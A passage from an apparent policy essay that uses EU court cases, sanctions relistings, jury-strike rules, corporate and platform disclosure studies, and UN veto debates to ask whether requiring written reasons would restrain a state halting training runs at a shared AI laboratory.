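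Parliament and the Council both thought this gave them too little control. In January 2013 they agreed to keep passing a law for each payment. The Commission warned them in February and April that it might withdraw the proposal, and withdrew it on 8 May. According to the Council, it and Parliament were about to finalise their agreement that day. The Council sued, and ten member states supported it. Peers (2015) calls the lawsuit a rare step.

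The Council argued that the Commission could withdraw a proposal only for objective causes, such as events having made it obsolete or years without progress. Otherwise, it said, the Commission could threaten withdrawal to influence lawmakers and veto any law it disliked. The Council added that the letter announcing the withdrawal cited a treaty article but gave no grounds. The Commission replied that withdrawing a proposal was an internal step to which Article 296 did not apply, and that it had in any case explained its reasons repeatedly in meetings.

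In *Council v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted on it, but that this power is not a veto. The Commission must therefore tell Parliament and the Council why it is withdrawing the proposal. If they challenge the withdrawal, it must support its grounds with "cogent evidence or arguments". Ankersmit (2015) notes in *Curtailing the Commission's right to withdraw* that the judgment allows challenges to a withdrawal's substance as well as its procedure.

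The Commission still won. The judges agreed that its letter did not give the grounds for the withdrawal, but its officials had explained them at four meetings beforehand, so Parliament and the Council already knew them. The judges then considered whether the grounds were good enough, and accepted that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if an amendment would defeat the proposal's purpose. The main purpose here was to speed up payments, and the amendment would have kept the slow procedure. It would also have made the payments harder to coordinate with the International Monetary Fund loans they were meant to supplement.

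The judges also checked whether the Commission had respected the duty of sincere cooperation between EU institutions, which required it to consider the concerns of Parliament and the Council before withdrawing its proposal. In January 2013 the Commission had offered a compromise with more consultation and detailed conditions for payments. It had begun to mention withdrawal within a month of learning that Parliament and the Council had united against its plan.

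The Commission had its own interest in the dispute, because the amendment would have denied it the power to approve payments. The Council accused it of acting for political convenience but did not plead misuse of powers, and the judges did not examine which motive had mattered more. The Commission could have won with the same arguments even if it had cared only about its own power.

A duty to cooperate could help a shared lab more than a duty to give written reasons. If members had to raise a danger with their partners before halting training, except in an emergency, the partners could offer to fix it. A member that feared the model would have reason to accept the offer, while one that wanted delay would have to keep giving its partners new objections.

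But the judges could limit the Commission's power because the treaties had never given it a veto. A halt right is a veto, so a reviewer would have little basis for imposing similar limits on M unless the founders stated the purposes for which a member may use that right.

### When a few lines are enough

The Court has accepted very short explanations. In 2015, public-service unions and employers agreed that staff in central government should have certain rights to information and consultation, and they asked the Commission to propose making the agreement EU law. Two years later, the Commission refused in a short letter. It argued, among other things, that governments are responsible for organising their own administrations and that many countries already gave staff such rights. In *EPSU v Commission* (2021), a case brought by the European Federation of Public Service Unions, the Court found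 the letter sufficient. The unions could tell why the Commission had refused, even if they thought its reasons were poor, and the Commission had wide discretion over whether to propose a law.

The judges in the withdrawal case relied on *Council v Bamba* (2012), in which the reasons were even briefer. The Council had frozen the assets of Nadiany Bamba, a newspaper publisher in Ivory Coast, after a disputed presidential election. It gave its reasons in about one sentence, accusing her of inciting hatred and spreading disinformation. The Court decided that this was enough for someone who knew the circumstances as well as she did.

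Banks have had more success when they complained of poor explanations. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, charges banks a levy for a rescue fund. Each bank's levy depends partly on its risk relative to the others, so the calculation uses its competitors' confidential data. In 2021 the Court of Justice annulled the 2017 levy on a German bank, Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, because the Board had not explained it adequately. IEU Monitoring's *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and SRB* reports that the lower court, the General Court, had reached the same conclusion, but the Court of Justice set aside its judgment for other errors.

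The Court let the Board keep each competitor's figures secret, but expected it to give the bank anonymised information that would let the bank understand the calculation. The founders of a shared lab could apply the same principle to a member whose evidence came from spies, letting it withhold the source but requiring it to name the capability it feared and say how confident it was.

The Board also lost cases over its 2021 levies. Agence Europe's *General Court of EU annuls three decisions on bank contributions* reports that in January 2024 the General Court annulled the levies on two Austrian banks and a French one because the Board had given inadequate reasons, after ruling on the levies on seven other banks the month before. The Board had set the 2021 levies three months before the Court of Justice ruled on the 2017 levy, so these defeats do not show that it ignored that ruling.

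These cases suggest that the less the readers already know, the more an institution has to write. The banks could not reconstruct a calculation that used other banks' data, whereas the Council had attended the meetings where the Commission explained itself. M's partners would be more like the Council, since they would sit on the laboratory's board and see the same test results. A short filing from M might therefore be enough under the EU test. To prevent M from reinterpreting its risk rationale later, the founders would have to require that the rationale be complete without reference to earlier discussions.

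### Adding reasons in court

The Single Resolution Board was also the defendant in *PB v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 29 January 2026. The Board had not reclassified PB, a temporary employee, to a higher grade. It had to compare his merits with those of his colleagues, but it never told him whether he had ranked below the successful candidates or had tied with them and lost on some other criterion. It offered further reasons only after he sued. In 2023 the General Court accepted those reasons because he could have inferred the likely reason from the opinion of an advisory committee, which had voted three to two against him.

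The Court of Justice set that judgment aside and annulled the Board's decision. According to Union Syndicale, it distinguished absent reasons from inadequate ones:

- If an institution gave no reasons, it cannot supply them in court. Reasons that are contradictory, unintelligible or too incomplete to follow count as no reasons at all.
- If it gave inadequate reasons, it can add to them only in exceptional cases, such as a recruitment competition with so many candidates that it could not write properly to each one in time. It must already have told the person its main reasons clearly. The Court must also make sure that the person has a fair chance to answer the additions.

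This resembles the American rule against post hoc reasons, although the EU version leaves a little more room for late explanations. The Commission won the withdrawal case despite sending a letter with no grounds, but in that case it had stated its own reasons before it acted. PB would have had to guess the Board's reasons from the opinion of a different body.

Oliver Mader, a lawyer who wrote the newsletter's commentary, thinks the General Court's approach would have encouraged administrations to leave out their reasons and wait to see who sued. He expects the stricter rule to apply wherever an institution has wide discretion. He also notes that an institution can still supply or correct its reasons when it answers an internal complaint, before a case reaches court. A shared lab could similarly give M time to complete a hurried filing, perhaps a few days, and then refuse any new reasons at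 the hearing.

When a court annuls an institution's decision, Article 266 TFEU obliges the institution to comply with the judgment, but it can often do so by reaching the same result with better reasons. In 2025, for example, the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to release text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of the drug company Pfizer. According to The Brussels Times' *The European Commission defies court ruling in Pfizergate*, the Commission responded by promising a new decision with "a more detailed explanation", but did not promise to release the messages.

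### How often sanctioned people stayed sanctioned

Sanctions provide the best evidence of what annulment changes, because the Council can put a name back on a sanctions list as soon as it has a better case. The first famous example involved Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze in 2001 because the United Nations had listed him as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. *Economic Sanctions, Procedural Rights and Judicial Scrutiny* describes his complaint that he had received no evidence, no reasons and no chance to give his side.

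The Court of Justice annulled Kadi's listing in 2008 but left it in force for three months so that the EU could correct the faults. The Commission sent him a summary of the UN's reasons and relisted him before the time ran out. Kadi then won again in the General Court and on appeal (Baudenbacher, *EU sanctions challenged at the courts*). The appeal judges found in 2013 that most of the new reasons were specific enough, but that none of the allegations could justify the sanctions, because they were either too vague or unsupported by evidence. The duty to give reasons had produced a document within three months, but deciding the case took another five years and a check on the evidence. By then the UN had already removed him from its own list.

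In *Foreign Affairs in Court*, Chachko (2019) examined how common such relistings were by compiling judgments on 204 individual sanctions against people and organisations linked to Iran and Syria and tracking what the EU did afterwards. The courts struck down 73% of the sanctions that first-time applicants challenged, on due process grounds, which include the right to a hearing as well as the right to reasons. The EU reimposed most of the annulled sanctions, and about two-thirds ultimately survived.

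About 73 of every 100 first-time challengers won, but only about 24 of those winners escaped the sanctions for good. The studies of American agencies that lost in court found a similar pattern.

Chachko argues that the process revealed which sanctions policymakers considered essential, because they dropped the ones they cared less about when they had to do the work again. This is close to what Stephenson's signalling theory predicts, although Chachko's data do not show that the sanctions they kept were the justified ones. As in that theory, a determined member like M would be among the most willing to file again.

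In several of the Iranian cases, the Council won the second time by changing its reasons. It had originally accused many companies of helping Iran's nuclear programme. The General Court annulled a batch of these listings in September 2013, and according to the National Law Review, the common problem was insufficient evidence. The Council then turned to claims that were easier to prove. In January 2015 the General Court annulled the listings of 40 shipping companies and a bank, Bank Tejarat. Within months the EU had relisted the bank and all but eight of the companies, according to Splash247's *EU reimposes trade sanctions on Iranian shipping companies*. The EU now said the bank supported the Iranian government by financing oil and gas projects.

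Lester (2016), in *EU court rejects 2 Iran re-listing cases*, notes several cases in which the EU courts annulled a first listing and upheld the second. The Council could also rewrite the criteria for listing. After one such change, it relisted Iran's national shipping line using facts it had known before the first listing, and the Court of Justice (2019) rejected the company's appeal.

The second reason may have been true from the start. A state-owned bank may well support its government, and a body that loses on one ground is entitled to look for a better one. But an official who does so has already decided on the result. Ynetnews reported that when the EU lost a case about NITC, Iran's main oil tanker company, in 2014, an official told Reuters that work was continuing on "remedial action for maintaining the entity on the list". Irish Legal News' *Lords committee calls on EU Council to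 codify standard of proof* reports that Baroness Kennedy, who chaired a 2017 British parliamentary inquiry, criticised relisting people on amended grounds.

Sometimes the Council has relisted a person without finding a new reason. In July 2022 it sanctioned Maya Tokareva, whose father runs the Russian pipeline company Transneft. The General Court annulled the listing two years later, and the Council listed her again. *Transneft CEO's Daughter Wins EU Sanctions Appeal* (Beaver, 2026) reports that the court annulled the new listing on 11 February 2026 because the Council had no fresh evidence. The official notice, *Sentencia del Tribunal General de 11 de febrero de 2026* (General Court, 2026), lists Article 266 among the issues, so the court was considering whether the Council had complied with the earlier judgment as well as whether its evidence was good.

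A win can also come too late to lift the sanctions, because the Council renews them periodically and the judgment may apply only to a listing that a later one has replaced. In April 2024 the General Court annulled the sanctions on two Russian businessmen, Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman, but RUSI's *The Strange Game of Oligarchs Challenging Sanctions* points out that the ruling covered only 2022 and 2023, and later listings kept their assets frozen. Mikhail Gutseriev, a businessman on the EU's Belarus list, won in May 2026 but stayed under sanctions because the Council had relisted him that February on the same basis, according to Global Sanctions' *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev’s February 2025 Belarus listing* (2026).

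M could outpace a reviewer in the same way with a series of short halts, unless the founders applied each decision to any later halt on the same grounds and required new evidence before M stopped training again.

Court review changed how the Council worked. Officials told the UK Parliament that, after losing in court, the EU began to notify people when it listed them and to gather more support for its reasons. In 2015 the Council won 30 sanctions cases and lost 15. That is a much better record than Chachko found for first-time challenges, although the 2015 figures may include challenges to relistings, which the Council was more likely to win. The improvement may have come from choosing targets more carefully, documenting the same choices better, or both.

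### Governments, judges and foreign policy

Article 296 applies to acts of EU institutions, not to the votes of individual governments. A law adopted by the Council must state reasons, but the ministers who voted for it need not explain their votes. If enough ministers vote against a proposal, there is no act to review. Article 31(2) of the Treaty on European Union, a foreign-policy provision, does require a government to give reasons when it blocks certain votes. Apart from that provision, the EU record shows how joint institutions respond to a duty to give reasons, whereas M is a state with its own voters and companies.

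States can also act alone after the joint body has given way. In March 2025 the Council took several people off its Russia list, and within days Latvia and Estonia imposed their own restrictions, according to European Business Magazine's *When Courts Rule but Sanctions Stay*. If part of a shared lab stood on M's territory, M could respond similarly to a reviewer's ruling, perhaps by using its domestic law to cut off the lab's electricity.

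The EU institutions also answer to a court whose jurisdiction they cannot refuse, and the Tokareva case suggests that even this does not guarantee compliance. States that share a laboratory might agree only to an advisory panel. They could then expect a duty to give reasons to have less effect than it did in the sanctions cases, where the Council changed its procedures after judges had annulled its decisions.

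The EU treaties exclude most foreign and security decisions from even that court's jurisdiction. It could hear the sanctions cases only because the treaties make an exception for sanctions on particular people and organisations. Koutrakos (2018), in *Judicial Review in the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy*, describes the traditional view that foreign and security decisions are sensitive responses to political crises and therefore unsuitable for judges. M would make the same argument about a halt it ordered for national security.

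The EU courts are also slow. *Council v Commission* took 23 months from the withdrawal to the judgment, and PB waited four and a half years, while M's company needs only four months.

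## When do required reasons turn into boilerplate?

Courts see only a small fraction of the reasons that officials and companies must write. Much of the rest is boilerplate, but some settings produce far more of it than others. Comparing these settings suggests what would tempt M to file its generic text (a) instead of a detailed one.

### Officials rarely refuse to explain

English law does not place public bodies under a general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them for particular decisions. Bell (2019), in *Reason-Giving in Administrative Law*, analysed 119 challenges to official reasons that courts heard between 2014 and 2018. In most of these cases, the official had given reasons and the claimant thought them inadequate. Few involved an official who refused to explain a decision at all, as in the handful of classic cases that scholars had concentrated on.

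She partly explains this in a blog post, *Systematically Studying Review of Reason-Giving* (2019), by noting that more than half of the cases involved a statute that specifically required reasons. Her sample can't show how common boilerplate is, because it includes only decisions that someone challenged in court. But it suggests that if a treaty required a risk rationale, M would file one, and its partners would then argue about whether it was good enough.

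English judges can be forgiving on that question. If a professional tribunal's reasons are unclear, the appeal court reads the material behind them. According to 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, the court should allow an appeal for inadequate reasons only if it still cannot understand the decision. A reviewer who treated M's filing that way would search the laboratory's test results for the argument M had failed to make. That would protect a sincere member that writes badly, but it would also let M leave the reviewer to find its argument.

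### Writing for the reader who can appeal

French judges have had to give reasons since 1790, when the revolutionaries wanted to end the arbitrary power of the old courts. Cohen (2012), in *Reason-Giving in Court Practice*, studied how judges in one administrative court gave reasons in 2006. She observed ten days of deportation hearings and took part in interviews with seven judges. A judge sitting alone either upheld or annulled each deportation order. Upholding an order took more writing because the judge had to answer every argument the migrant had raised, whereas a single good ground was enough to annul it.

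One of them, whom Cohen calls Judge B, kept an electronic "reasons database". Before each hearing he cut and pasted from it to draft a judgment against the migrant, and if the hearing changed his mind, he deleted the surplus arguments. He annulled about 20% of the orders that came before him, compared with about 25% for the whole court. Cohen suspects that preparing a rejection made him more likely to reject. He may also have already tended to side with the authorities and found the method convenient.

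Liu's judges were less biased when they wrote their reasons before deciding, but Judge B wrote the reasons for one particular outcome before he had heard the case. A member of a shared lab might likewise keep a draft rationale ready for emergencies. The member could then file quickly, but the draft would have to be generic, and having it ready would make a halt easier to order.

The prospect of an appeal made Judge C write more. He told Cohen that the prefecture, the local authority that issued the deportation orders, could easily appeal against a three-line judgment but had to answer every argument in a two-page one. The court's chief judge assessed his colleagues mainly by the number and nature of the appeals against them, and read a judgment only when someone had appealed. All seven judges disliked losing an appeal brought by the prefecture, while appeals by migrants worried them much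 less. They therefore wrote mainly to persuade the prefecture when they annulled an order.

Some judges also wrote for the migrants. Judge F upheld an order against a man who had moved in with his partner after the prefecture issued it, because only his situation on the date of issue counted legally. The judge planned to explain this in detail so that the man would know he had a better chance of contesting the next order. The seven interviews, all in one court, suggest that writers put their effort into persuading the readers who matter to them, but they can't establish how French judges behave in general.

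### Explaining a jury strike

American jury selection offers a closer parallel to the halt right. In a peremptory challenge, or strike, a lawyer removes a potential juror, traditionally without having to explain why. Since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor has had to explain a strike that the defence challenges as racial. The judge follows three steps:

1. The defence presents enough evidence to suggest racial discrimination.
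2. The prosecutor gives a reason that has nothing to do with race.
3. The judge decides whether the defence has proved purposeful discrimination.

In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor's reason need not be persuasive or even plausible at the second step, as long as it is neutral. At the third step, the judge considers whether it is believable. The prosecutor in a Missouri robbery trial had struck two Black men, saying that one had long, curly, unkempt hair, the longest on the panel, and that both had a moustache and a goatee. A federal appeals court required a plausible link between such a reason and a person's ability to serve on a jury, but the Supreme Court held that this merged the second and third steps. The dissent objected that even a silly or superstitious reason would now get through the second step.

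The remark about hair described one man, and anyone in the courtroom could check it, so it was not boilerplate. But it had no obvious connection with the trial. A reviewer at a shared lab would likewise have to ask whether a true and specific fact about the model is a reason to stop training it.

Trial judges can reject a poor reason at the third step, but appeal courts seldom overrule them when they accept one. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (Semel, Downard and colleagues, 2020) examines 683 decisions by California's appeal courts from 2006 to 2018. Almost all concerned strikes by prosecutors, mostly against Black jurors. The courts found a *Batson* error in 18 cases, or 2.6%, according to figures from SDAP, a California programme that supports defence lawyers in criminal appeals. The reasons in the other cases may still have been false, because appeal judges usually defer to the trial judge,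 who was in the room.

Prosecutors are more likely to lose when the transcript contradicts their reasons. *Points and Authorities* (2016), a training note from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, covers one such defeat, *People v. Arellano*. The appeal court found that some of the prosecutor's reasons for striking a Black juror were contrary to the evidence from jury selection. Prosecutors could learn from that case to give accurate reasons, or to give reasons that no transcript can contradict, such as a juror's posture or tone of voice.

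### California's list of suspect reasons

Under a 2020 California law, judges in criminal trials since 2022 have had to presume that certain familiar reasons are invalid. These include a juror's distrust of the police, close relationship with someone who has been arrested, neighbourhood, and clothes or appearance. The Missouri prosecutor's remark about hair would therefore be presumed invalid, as would any reason that applied equally to a juror from another group whom the prosecutor did not strike. A prosecutor can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the reason has nothing to do with bias. If the prosecutor objects to a juror's manner, the judge or the opposing lawyer must have noticed it too.

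The defence also no longer has to prove what the prosecutor intended. The judge must disallow a strike if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable observer would see race as a factor. The law takes much the same approach as Washington State's 2018 rule, on which Semel (2024) and her colleagues at Berkeley had modelled their own recommendations.

According to SDAP, most reasons for strikes are now presumptively invalid. Advocate Magazine's *Ending the legislative year with a bang* notes that the law was due to extend to civil trials in January 2026. It is unclear whether prosecutors now strike fewer Black and Latino jurors or have switched to reasons that are not presumptively invalid.

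A shared lab's treaty could contain a similar list. Reviewers could presume a reason inadequate if it cites "unacceptable safety risks" without evidence, or if it applied equally to an earlier run that M had allowed to finish. M would then have to replace filing (a) with something more specific, but it could still file the detailed pretext (c).

California's reasonable-observer test might catch filing (c), since anyone who knew that M's company was four months behind would suspect a commercial motive. But under the same test, almost every halt by a member with an AI industry would look suspect, including the sincere ones. Wrongly blocking a sincere halt is riskier than wrongly blocking a strike in jury selection, which only keeps a juror the prosecutor did not want.

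### Companies that explain themselves once a year

Many countries have corporate governance codes that recommend, for example, that most directors be independent or that different people serve as chair and chief executive. Under a system called "comply or explain", a listed company can depart from a recommendation if it says why. The company publishes these explanations for its shareholders once a year, so it doesn't need standard text to cope with volume or urgency.

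Companies often use standard text even when they must explain why they depart from a corporate governance code. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose over time, but companies that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative explanations. A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics, found that more than 60% of departures lacked an adequate explanation. Some companies merely reported the departure, and others gave a general or limited explanation.

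This is important evidence about M because it removes the most obvious excuse for boilerplate. Companies probably write boilerplate because little happens to them when they explain themselves badly. Shareholders can vote against the directors or sell their shares, but when profits are good they may not bother over a weak paragraph about the chair. M's partners would care much more about a halt, because it would leave their own expensive equipment idle.

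### Millions of statements a day

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content. This statement of reasons must include the facts, the rule the user broke, and whether software made the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls it the most developed existing record with prescribed contents for individual decisions. Platforms also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

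*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms had up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts behind each decision.

| Platform | Share of all statements | What it wrote about the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | 52.2% | One template in 99.5% of its statements, listing the kinds of information it may consider |
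| TikTok | 17.1% | A short sentence in 98.5% of its statements, saying that it had acted on its own initiative |
| Facebook | 9.8% | One of two sentences, saying that the content or the account violated its terms |
| Instagram | 0.7% | The same two sentences as Facebook |

Google Shopping's entries were about eight times as long as Facebook's but no more informative about any particular decision. Length is a poor measure of effort when a company can paste the same paragraph millions of times.

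Volume explains much of this, but not all. AliExpress, the Chinese-owned marketplace, gave specific explanations for 173,292 decisions in those ten days, for example that a seller had chosen the wrong brand name for a product. It wrote most of them in Chinese, which few European readers could have used. Booking.com filed only about 500 statements a day and reported no automated decisions, yet it cited the same contract clause every time. The clause may have been the right one, but readers couldn't learn from it how the cases differed.

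The design of the form may also encourage standard answers. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that platforms must choose one of 17 categories for each decision, including "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Breaking a platform's rules on fraud or violence also breaks its terms, so both the specific category and the vague one apply. The form has no rule for choosing between them, and the vague one may be safer for a platform worried about enforcement.

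To test the categories, Ranucci and colleagues had a language model sort passages from 447 policy documents. The catch-all made up 21.4% of the model's labels, more than any other category, even though the model had no legal risk to avoid. This is weak evidence, because a human reader agreed with only about 30% of the model's labels in a small sample. The overlap between categories is easier to see in the form itself.

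Many platforms also give little information beyond what is required, according to two studies cited by Ranucci and colleagues. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) found that social media platforms seldom fill in the optional fields. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly half of the platforms it analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory label.

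A platform that files no reasons risks an investigation, but the risk is less obvious if it files a useless sentence, because the law requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" without setting a benchmark. Outsiders also cannot easily challenge the sentence, because the database omits the content that the platform removed.

### Which of these pressures would reach a halt

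The **volume** of filings would hardly encourage boilerplate at a shared lab, because M might halt only one run in several years and its ministers could give the filing their full attention. The risk would grow if M halted runs repeatedly and reused its text, as a government can when it renews border controls every few months. But boilerplate also appears under the corporate codes, where people write very little.

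**Fixed lists of accepted phrases** would come from the founders themselves. Earlier evidence supported agreeing in advance which results justify a halt, and that still holds if the treaty names a test and a score. A list of broad headings such as "cyber risk" and "loss of control" would work more like the platforms' form, because M could pick one and write nothing more. The founders would probably need an "other" heading for unforeseen dangers. They could require more explanation under it than under the rest, whereas the platforms' form requires no extra detail for its vaguest label.

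M's partners would study every sentence of its rationale, so the lack of a reader would not be a problem. Unlike readers of the EU database, they could also see the test results behind the rationale.

**The lack of a penalty** is the most serious of the five. Facebook's content stays down and a company keeps its chair, however poor the explanation. If M's halt also stands whatever M writes, M gains nothing from a detailed filing. The French judges wrote more when a bad opinion could lead to a lost appeal and a worse assessment. An automatic restart could be dangerous, so M would need a different penalty, such as paying for the idle machines until it filed an adequate rationale. On the earlier estimate for a $20.6 billion cluster, that would be about $14 million a day.

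**Fear that detail will be used against its author** would be strong as well. M's partners might sue for their losses, quote the filing in the next dispute, or use it to learn what M's intelligence service knows. This fear made Judge C write more but may make platforms write less, perhaps because their reviewers punish different things. Judge C wrote a detailed opinion because he expected trouble over a thin one. A prosecutor expects trouble if the transcript contradicts a stated reason, so a vague reason is safer. If M could lose a case over a false statement but not over an empty one, its lawyers would advise it to write "unacceptable safety risks".

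Two of the five pressures, volume and the lack of a reader, would therefore not apply to a halt. The founders could control the list of headings and the penalty. They could reduce M's fear, but not eliminate it, by letting M file sensitive details under seal.

### Tailored text at almost no cost

So far, boilerplate has been easier to write than reasons specific to one decision. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, remove most of that difference because they can write about any set of facts in seconds.

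Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the effect in a market where tailored writing used to take work. On Freelancer.com, an employer posts a small job and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. They collected about 2.7 million proposals for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18 using nine questions, such as whether the freelancer had read the job description and avoided boilerplate. Proposals copied almost entirely from one of the freelancer's own earlier proposals got no marks for tailoring.

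They then compared proposals from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with proposals for jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average time from opening the job post to applying | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $26 | $15 |

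Proposals became more tailored while freelancers spent less time on them, and employers gave the tailoring less weight. The change is larger than the last row shows, because scores were more spread out in the later period. The value of one extra point fell from about $9 to about $3.

Employers had good reason to change. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more, and those with more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals from the platform's own AI writing tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time.

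Some of the fall may have happened because employers read each proposal less carefully, as the average job attracted 29 proposals before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the earlier market and removed the written signal from it. In that simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

In a shared lab, the same change would weaken Stephenson's costly signal. If software cut the effort of writing an adequate rationale from 6 units to 1, the idle objector in the earlier example, who valued a halt at 4, would halt the run too. A sincere member with few engineers would benefit, though, because it could describe a real danger as fluently as a larger member.

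Partners could also no longer rely on filings growing more alike as a warning of boilerplate. A member could use a language model to word every pretext differently and refer to the latest test, so variety and detail would no longer show that the duty was working.

Unlike the freelancers' employers, who could not test an applicant's ability before hiring, M's partners can repeat the test that its rationale cites, and fluent prose will not change the result. They could also use language models to compare each claim in a filing with the laboratory's records. Ranucci and colleagues found low agreement between a model and a human reader, which is a reason for caution, although they used GPT-4.1, which was already well behind the best models when their paper appeared. Filing (c) would pass even a reliable machine check, because its facts are right and the check would confirm only the facts.

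## Have states been restrained by having to explain vetoes and suspensions?

Most of the evidence so far concerns officials, judges and companies, whereas M is a sovereign state. Governments have also had to explain vetoes, suspensions and withdrawals to one another, usually without a court that could overrule them. There is less evidence about them than about the American agencies or the EU institutions, but their position is much closer to M's.

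### A debate in place of a written explanation

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, can each veto its substantive resolutions, and the UN Charter does not require them to say why. *Enhancing the accountability, transparency and effectiveness of the Security Council* (2012), a draft General Assembly resolution proposed by Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland, recommended that permanent members explain their reasons for casting a veto or announcing that they would. The explanation should address whether the veto was consistent with the Charter and international law, and every UN member should get a copy.

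This draft was much weaker than the duty M would face. It only recommended measures for the permanent members to consider, and nobody could have rejected a poor explanation, but the five still opposed it. Switzerland's ambassador, Paul Seger, withdrew the draft on 16 May 2012, saying that the permanent members feared the proposals could be "divisive or be used against them", according to the United Nations' *Switzerland Withdraws Draft Resolution in General Assembly* (2012). The UN's chief lawyer had also advised that it would need a two-thirds majority.

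The permanent members' resistance to the draft suggests that they saw written reasons as more than an empty formality. But they may have objected more to another of its 20 recommendations, which was against using the veto to block action on genocide and war crimes.

Ten years later the General Assembly, where all UN members sit, adopted Resolution 76/262, *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022). It requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless the Assembly is meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The vetoing state may speak first but does not have to speak, although Colombia's ambassador told the Assembly in 2024 that the resolution obliged permanent members to report on their vetoes.

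Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) calls it a common misconception that states must explain their vetoes, but notes that every permanent member that cast a veto has chosen to speak at the debate that followed. Staying silent would have left the floor to the state's critics. M would probably feel the same pressure, so the founders could expect it to offer some explanation even without a formal duty.

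France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 83 states that sponsored the resolution. Security Council Report suggests reasons for their support. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and had already vetoed a resolution about it. France and Britain had not cast a veto since 1989, and many American vetoes concerned Israel, which the Assembly often discussed anyway, so the resolution placed little burden on the three states. Members of a shared lab might likewise support a strict duty to give reasons if they never expected to halt a run themselves.

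### Twice as many vetoes

The number of vetoes has risen since the resolution. The table compares the four years before 26 April 2022 with the four years after, using the list in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* and the more recent table in United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026).

| | April 2018 to April 2022 | April 2022 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
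| Draft resolutions vetoed | 9 | 18 |
| Individual vetoes on those drafts | 14 | 22 |
| Drafts about Gaza or the Palestinian question | 1 | 9 |
| Drafts about anything else | 8 | 9 |

Seven of the 18 drafts failed in 2024, the most in any year since 1986. In 2025 permanent members vetoed two drafts and two amendments. They had vetoed three more drafts by mid-November 2026. In April China and Russia vetoed one on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and in September they vetoed another on a panel monitoring sanctions on Iran. Russia alone vetoed one on Western Sahara in October.

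Other published totals differ from these, mostly because people count different things:

- **Votes or drafts.** China and Russia often veto the same draft. The seven drafts of 2024 drew eight vetoes.
- **Amendments.** The library's list leaves out one amendment that the United States vetoed in December 2023 and two that Russia vetoed in February 2025. United Nations University includes them but treats the two Russian vetoes as one.
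- **Failed drafts.** A draft needs nine votes in favour, and a permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* reported a veto of a text that had only four votes in favour. The American vote against Russia's rival text on Western Sahara was not a veto either, as Lederer (2026) explains in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, because only three members supported the text.

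Diplomats also count vetoes differently. In the UN General Assembly's *71st plenary meeting* (2024), Italy counted nine vetoes over the past year and the United Arab Emirates counted 13. Italy's figure matches the library's list of drafts, while the Emirates' is one higher than the number of individual votes in United Nations University's table.

Sources also disagree on the number of debates. Delegates quoted in the United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto* (2025) cited 17 vetoes and 17 meetings, but Security Council Report lists only 13 debates under the resolution to the end of 2025. The delegates probably included the emergency special sessions in which the Assembly handled the other vetoes.

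The doubling is weak evidence that having to face the Assembly restrains nobody, because the resolution came two months into a major war and a second one began in Gaza eighteen months later. Excluding drafts on Gaza and the Palestinian question, the number of vetoed drafts rose only from eight to nine. Nobody knows how many drafts would have been vetoed without the resolution.

The resolution may even have increased the number of vetoes, which depends on the sponsors of drafts as well as on the states with a veto. Sri Lanka's representative told the Assembly that states sometimes put a draft to the vote knowing it will fail, to record support for a cause. A guaranteed debate makes that tactic more attractive because it makes a veto more embarrassing: the vetoing state has to defend itself before the whole membership.

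A shared lab would find a count of halts just as hard to interpret, because a rise might only mean that the models had become more dangerous. A better test would be whether groundless halts became rarer, but UN records do not show which vetoes were groundless.

Individual cases show little sign of restraint. Russia vetoed an extension of cross-border aid to north-west Syria in July 2022, explained its veto in an Assembly debate, and vetoed another extension a year later. Ecuador has called the debates an indispensable deterrent, and Bangladesh thought they could discourage some unjustified vetoes. But Brazil's representative said the meetings had often served to amplify accusations, according to the United Nations' *On Heels of Two Vetoes Cast in Security Council*. In the 14 debates that United Nations University had recorded by August 2026, the Assembly adopted no resolution in response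 to the veto.

### What the vetoing states said

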